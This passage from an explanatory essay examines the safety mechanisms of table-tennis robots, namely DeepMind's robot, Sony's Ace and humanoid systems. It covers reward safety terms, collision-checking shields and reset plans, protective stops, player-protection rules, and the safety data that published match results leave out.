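3. People played against the real robot while cameras recorded the balls they hit.
4. The researchers added these balls to the collection and went back to step 2.

They repeated this cycle seven times for rallies and twice for serves. Over three months, more than 50 opponents took part, and the collection grew to about 14,200 rally balls and 3,400 serves.

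The researchers considered training on the real robot too slow. An earlier version had needed six hours of practice on hardware to learn to cooperate with a single person. Training in simulation also kept the robot from making random exploratory movements in front of people. But each cycle still put new policies on the real robot, and the people who played in step 3 were the first to face them.

Even unskilled opponents can take a learned policy outside its training conditions. After several rounds with mostly intermediate players, the robot played badly against beginners, which the researchers hadn't expected. Beginners' balls were often slower and higher than the ones it had practised with. The sixth cycle therefore concentrated on more than 20 beginners.

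The simulated reward included several safety terms. The robot lost points for every time step it touched itself or the table, and earned points for keeping its speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) low. The researchers included these terms because abrupt movements can make the real arm shut down. They also chose a training algorithm that tries random changes to the network's weights and shifts the weights towards the changes that score well. Two standard alternatives, PPO and soft actor-critic, had produced noticeably jerkier movements.

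### The space above the table

These rewards discourage collisions but can't prevent them, so the robot also had a fixed limit on how close the paddle could get to the table. *Robotic Table Tennis* (D'Ambrosio, Abelian and colleagues, 2023) describes the safety layer of the system the 2024 robot is based on. Each command first goes to a simplified simulator. If the simulated robot touches an obstacle, a repulsive force pushes it away, and the real robot receives the corrected command. The simulator's obstacles are larger than the real ones, and extra obstacles block off areas that the robot should never enter.

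Some margin is necessary because the robot doesn't follow its commands exactly. In the 2024 system, a command took about 71 milliseconds to take effect in the arm and 84 milliseconds in the rail that moves the arm towards or away from the table. If the two delays were equal, the robot would follow the approved path slightly late and still avoid the stationary table. But the rail lags 13 milliseconds behind the arm, and at 2 m/s it travels 2.6 centimetres in that time. If the rail pulls the arm back from the table while the arm lowers the paddle, the paddle can be 2.6 centimetres closer to the table's edge than the simulator calculated.

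The margin makes low balls hard to return. Suppose the paddle is 15 centimetres across and its lowest point must stay 5 centimetres above the table. If the robot holds it upright, the centre of the paddle is 12.5 centimetres above the table. A ball that bounces only 6 centimetres high then meets the paddle 1 centimetre from its bottom edge.

Skilled opponents exploited this by hitting balls with underspin, which stay low after they bounce. Players who mentioned underspin in their comments after the second and third games were significantly more likely to have won. The robot returned about half of the balls with some underspin and hardly any with a lot of it.

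The robot also had to recognise spin, because it used different skills to return topspin and underspin serves. In tests before the study, it recognised only 40% of underspin serves. In a separate trial with five players, in which the human could score directly from a serve, the robot won only one match. D'Ambrosio and colleagues attribute this result to both the safety margin and the poor recognition of spin, but they didn't test the two separately, so we don't know how many points the robot lost because of the margin.

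A human opponent looks for shots that the robot can't return, and a safety layer creates some of them by keeping the paddle away from the table. Engineers are therefore under pressure to reduce that distance. D'Ambrosio and colleagues suggest software that would distinguish between types of contact with the table and let the paddle get closer in some cases. Such a change could help the robot win more matches but also make it hit the table more often.

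### Protective stops and replayed points

The arm's manufacturer built in another safety system, which stops the arm immediately when it detects a problem. The 2023 paper reports that avoiding these stops took careful work because the robot operated close to its limits. In the 2024 matches, the referee replayed the point if the robot went into a protective stop. The published match statistics don't include the number of stops, and the robot's 45% win rate doesn't reflect them because replayed points don't affect the score.

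The researchers also discarded two matches because the motion capture system kept failing. This is reasonable in a study of playing skill, but a safety study would need to keep those matches, since faulty sensors are a common cause of unsafe states.

The table kept the players away from the robot, and so did the robot's limited reach, which fell short of balls that landed very close to the net. Every participant was an adult and received a safety briefing, and staff stood by during the match. The motion capture system tracked the player's paddle rather than their body, so if someone had walked around the table, staff would probably have had to stop the robot.

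Some players found the robot intimidating and loud, but 26 of the 29 accepted an offer of extra playing time. This suggests they felt safe, which is weak evidence that they were safe. Even if nobody was hurt in any of the 29 matches, the injury rate could still be as high as about 10% per match by the 3/n rule.

### How Ace checks its movements

Ace has two sliding joints and six rotating ones. It is much faster than DeepMind's robot, with a delay of about 20 milliseconds between seeing the ball and moving, compared with roughly 100. Its safety procedure has to be fast too. Dürr and colleagues describe the following steps, which Ace repeats every 32 milliseconds during a rally:

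1. The policy chooses an action, which the program converts into a target position, speed and acceleration for each joint.
2. An optimiser plans a smooth *trajectory segment* towards this target, lasting 32 milliseconds.
3. A second planner computes a *reset plan*, which starts at the end of the segment and brings the robot to rest.
4. The program checks both the segment and the reset plan for collisions.

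Planning the reset takes about 1 millisecond, and the collision checks take about 1.5. The program has 5 milliseconds for the whole calculation, so it can finish before the robot reaches the end of the current segment.

The optimiser in step 2 requires each segment to end with every joint in an invariant set. From any state in this set, the joint can stay within its limits on position, speed and acceleration indefinitely without exceeding a limit on jerk. If a joint turns at 5 radians per second towards its mechanical stop and can brake at 100 radians per second squared, it needs 0.125 radians, or about 7 degrees, to stop, so the segment can't end any closer to the stop than that. In practice the joint needs more room, because the limit on jerk means that braking has to build up gradually.

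This calculation treats each joint separately, so it can't detect when a combination of permitted joint angles would push the racket into the table. The collision checks in step 4 detect this. They cover the reset plan as well as the segment, because a collision-free segment could still end in a doomed state, with the racket moving down too fast to stop above the table. Checking the reset plan reveals such a collision before the robot starts the segment.

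If a check fails, the robot can still stop, because the reset plan from the previous round begins where the current segment ends and has already passed its check. Thumm and Althoff's shield for robot arms near people uses its last verified stop in the same way, and Ace presumably plans a reset for every segment for this reason. The guarantee depends on the first segment being safe and on the robot following its plans accurately.

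Resets are also part of normal play. After a stroke, the reset plan can take the arm to a posture from which it can move quickly in many directions for the next ball. The number of resets is therefore a poor measure of how often the safety checks intervened. Dürr and colleagues compare Ace with its human opponents on speed, spin and reach, but the comparison doesn't include failed checks or emergency stops.

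A reset can also be fast. In the April 2025 matches, the racket reached its highest recorded speed, 19.8 m/s, during a reset, while its highest speed when hitting a ball was 11.5 m/s. The robot is safe once it has come to rest, but a person in its path during the reset would be at risk.

Serves work differently because Ace can prepare them in advance. The planner for serves ignores collisions, since including them would make its calculations much slower. A search program tries many serves in simulation, and a separate check rejects the ones that would cause a collision. For the April 2025 matches, the team selected 15 serves to use against elite players and 13 against professionals.

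### What the checks depend on

None of the reward terms that Dürr and colleagues list for rallies penalizes collisions. Ace's policy may therefore have had little incentive to keep away from the table, except when a blocked movement made it miss the ball. As with the policies that trained only with a barrier filter, removing the checks could be dangerous even if the robot had played hundreds of points without a collision.

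One advantage of this arrangement is that the checks don't depend on which policy is running. In 2025, the team had ten rally policies and changed which ones it used, and how it chose between them, from game to game. The policies could request different movements, but the same program checked all of those requests.

The checks depend on the motors, because a joint that lacks the force to follow its planned path may let the racket leave the space that the program checked. Mukai, Adodin and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players*, describe how hard this is to avoid at high speed. In earlier experiments with an industrial robot, air resistance on the racket was enough to cause alarm stops at some racket angles, though they estimate this force at only 5.8 newtons at 20 m/s.

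Mukai and colleagues also used movements recorded in games against elite players to calculate how much of each motor's available force would remain unused at the most demanding moment. For the second rotating joint, it was under 6%, and they predicted that a larger motor would raise it to more than 50%. The upgrade was meant to improve Ace's play, but it should also make the collision checks more reliable if Ace doesn't use all the extra force to move faster.

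### What kept players away from Ace

Ace can reach all the way to the net, so distance alone doesn't protect a player who leans over the table. Mukai and colleagues report two safety changes to the official rules. Players may not enter the opponent's side of the court, and they don't change ends between games. An automatic feeder supplies the balls for Ace's serves, so nobody has to hand them to the robot.

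A player could still break the first rule by accident, for example while lunging for a short ball. At 11.5 m/s, Ace's racket would cover the 1.37 metres from the end of the table to the net in about 0.12 seconds. Elite players take about 0.23 seconds to react to what they see, so they couldn't rely on pulling their hand back in time. The policy couldn't be expected to avoid the hand either, because its inputs describe the ball, the robot and the type of shot, but not the player.

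The racket weighs about 180 grams. At 20 m/s, it has 36 joules of kinetic energy, not counting the arm's, which is 120 times the limit in the ContactRL handover experiment. If the racket came loose during a swing, it could cross the net even if every planned movement had passed its collision check.

The matches tested only part of the space Ace can move in. In the April 2025 matches, its racket stayed within an area of 2.3 by 2.4 metres, about 43% of the 3.6 by 3.6 metres it can reach. An opponent who plays wider shots could draw the robot into positions that never occurred in those matches.

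### Sony's later results

Sony has since reported much better results against professionals. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) lists matches against eight professionals between February and April 2026 and reports that Ace beat seven of them at least once. They include Miu Hirano, a two-time Olympic silver medallist in the team event, and Miyuu Kihara, who was ranked 26th in the world in women's singles. Mukai and colleagues, who also work for Sony, instead count nine opponents and eight defeated.

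These are the company's own results, and Ace played five of the nine listed sessions without external umpires. Three of the seven defeated professionals lost to Ace only in those sessions. The other four lost to it at least once in front of licensed umpires, so the evidence that Ace improved doesn't come only from internal matches.

The results are less informative about safety because Sony AI reports the score of every game but not the number of collisions, failed checks or stops. An umpire would notice a racket hitting the table, but not a dangerous command that the safety layer blocked.

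Ace also changed considerably between 2025 and 2026. It received stronger motors and lighter parts, and a single, larger network replaced its collection of policies. A new reward encouraged it to move into position before the ball arrived. Sony AI says Ace now moves faster and hits the ball harder. Even a perfect safety record from April 2025 would therefore be limited evidence that the 2026 robot is safe.

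### Did the robots learn during matches?

Neither robot changed the networks that controlled its movements while it was playing, but both could learn which of their existing options worked best.

DeepMind's robot had 17 separate policies, which the researchers call skills: 13 for rallies and 4 for returning serves. After each shot in a rally, it updated a number H for each rally skill, which represents how strongly it prefers that skill:

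change in H = α(R − R̄)(Z − P)

R is 1 if the robot's shot landed on the opponent's side and 0 otherwise, and R̄ is the average of R so far. Z is 1 for the skill it used and 0 for the others, P is the probability of choosing each skill, and α is a step size. Suppose α is 0.1, half of the robot's shots have landed, and it had a 20% chance of choosing the skill it used. That skill's H rises by 0.04 if the shot lands and falls by 0.04 if it misses. The robot kept these preferences for all three games against an opponent, then reset them to the same initial values for the next opponent.

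Many preferences for forehand skills changed by 50% or more during a match, while those for backhand skills hardly changed. Changing preferences is much safer than adjusting a network's weights, because the researchers had already tested every skill on the real robot. But R measures only whether the ball landed, so a skill that repeatedly brought the paddle close to the table could still end up with the highest preference.

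The robot also had to commit to one skill for each incoming ball. In a test where it could choose again at every time step, the share of its shots that landed fell from 64% to 56%, because changing skills during a swing left the arm in positions that the new skill hadn't been trained for. Air-HocKIT avoided the same danger by returning its arm to a starting posture.

Ace learned even less during its matches. Against professionals in 2025, it gave each prepared serve a score, which rose when Ace won the point and fell when it lost. Ace was more likely to reuse serves with higher scores. Against elite players, it varied the spin without learning which serves worked. Sony AI's *Ace Research Project* describes training the control policy itself in simulation before using it on the real robot. Between the 2025 and 2026 matches, the team retrained it with shots recorded from professional opponents.

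The robots' movement policies had finished learning before these matches, so the matches don't show that a robot could safely explore new strokes while playing against a person.

### Robots that share a side, and robots that can fall

*The Effect of Robot Skill Level and Communication in Rapid, Proximate Human-Robot* (2023) describes a table tennis robot built to play on the same side of the table as a person, without the table between them. A vision system tracks points on the person's body. If any point enters the robot's safety region, the robot cancels its stroke and rejects all further commands. Its strokes are also fixed in advance, which makes its movements more predictable than those of a learned policy.

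The researchers limited the speed of the robot's hand to 3.5 m/s in case a collision happened anyway. If detecting a person and stopping took a tenth of a second, the hand could travel up to 35 centimetres in that time. Ace's racket, which Mukai and colleagues measured at a peak speed of 22 m/s, could travel up to 2.2 metres. A rule that stops the robot when someone enters a region is therefore much easier to apply to a slow robot, and people would need to stay much further away from a robot fast enough to beat professionals.

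Humanoid robots add the danger of falling. *HITTER*, the humanoid system mentioned in the previous section, also played against people and could return smashes 0.42 seconds after the opponent hit them. Its longest rally lasted 106 consecutive shots and ended when the robot hit the ball into the net, so the robot stayed on its feet for at least that long. But estimating how often it falls would require counting falls over all rallies, not just the longest.

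*From Hitter to Player* (2026) separates a humanoid's strokes from its strategy in competitive table tennis, much as DeepMind did for its arm. A humanoid may fall if it stops mid-movement, so a reset plan like Ace's would have to include the steps the robot needs to stay upright.
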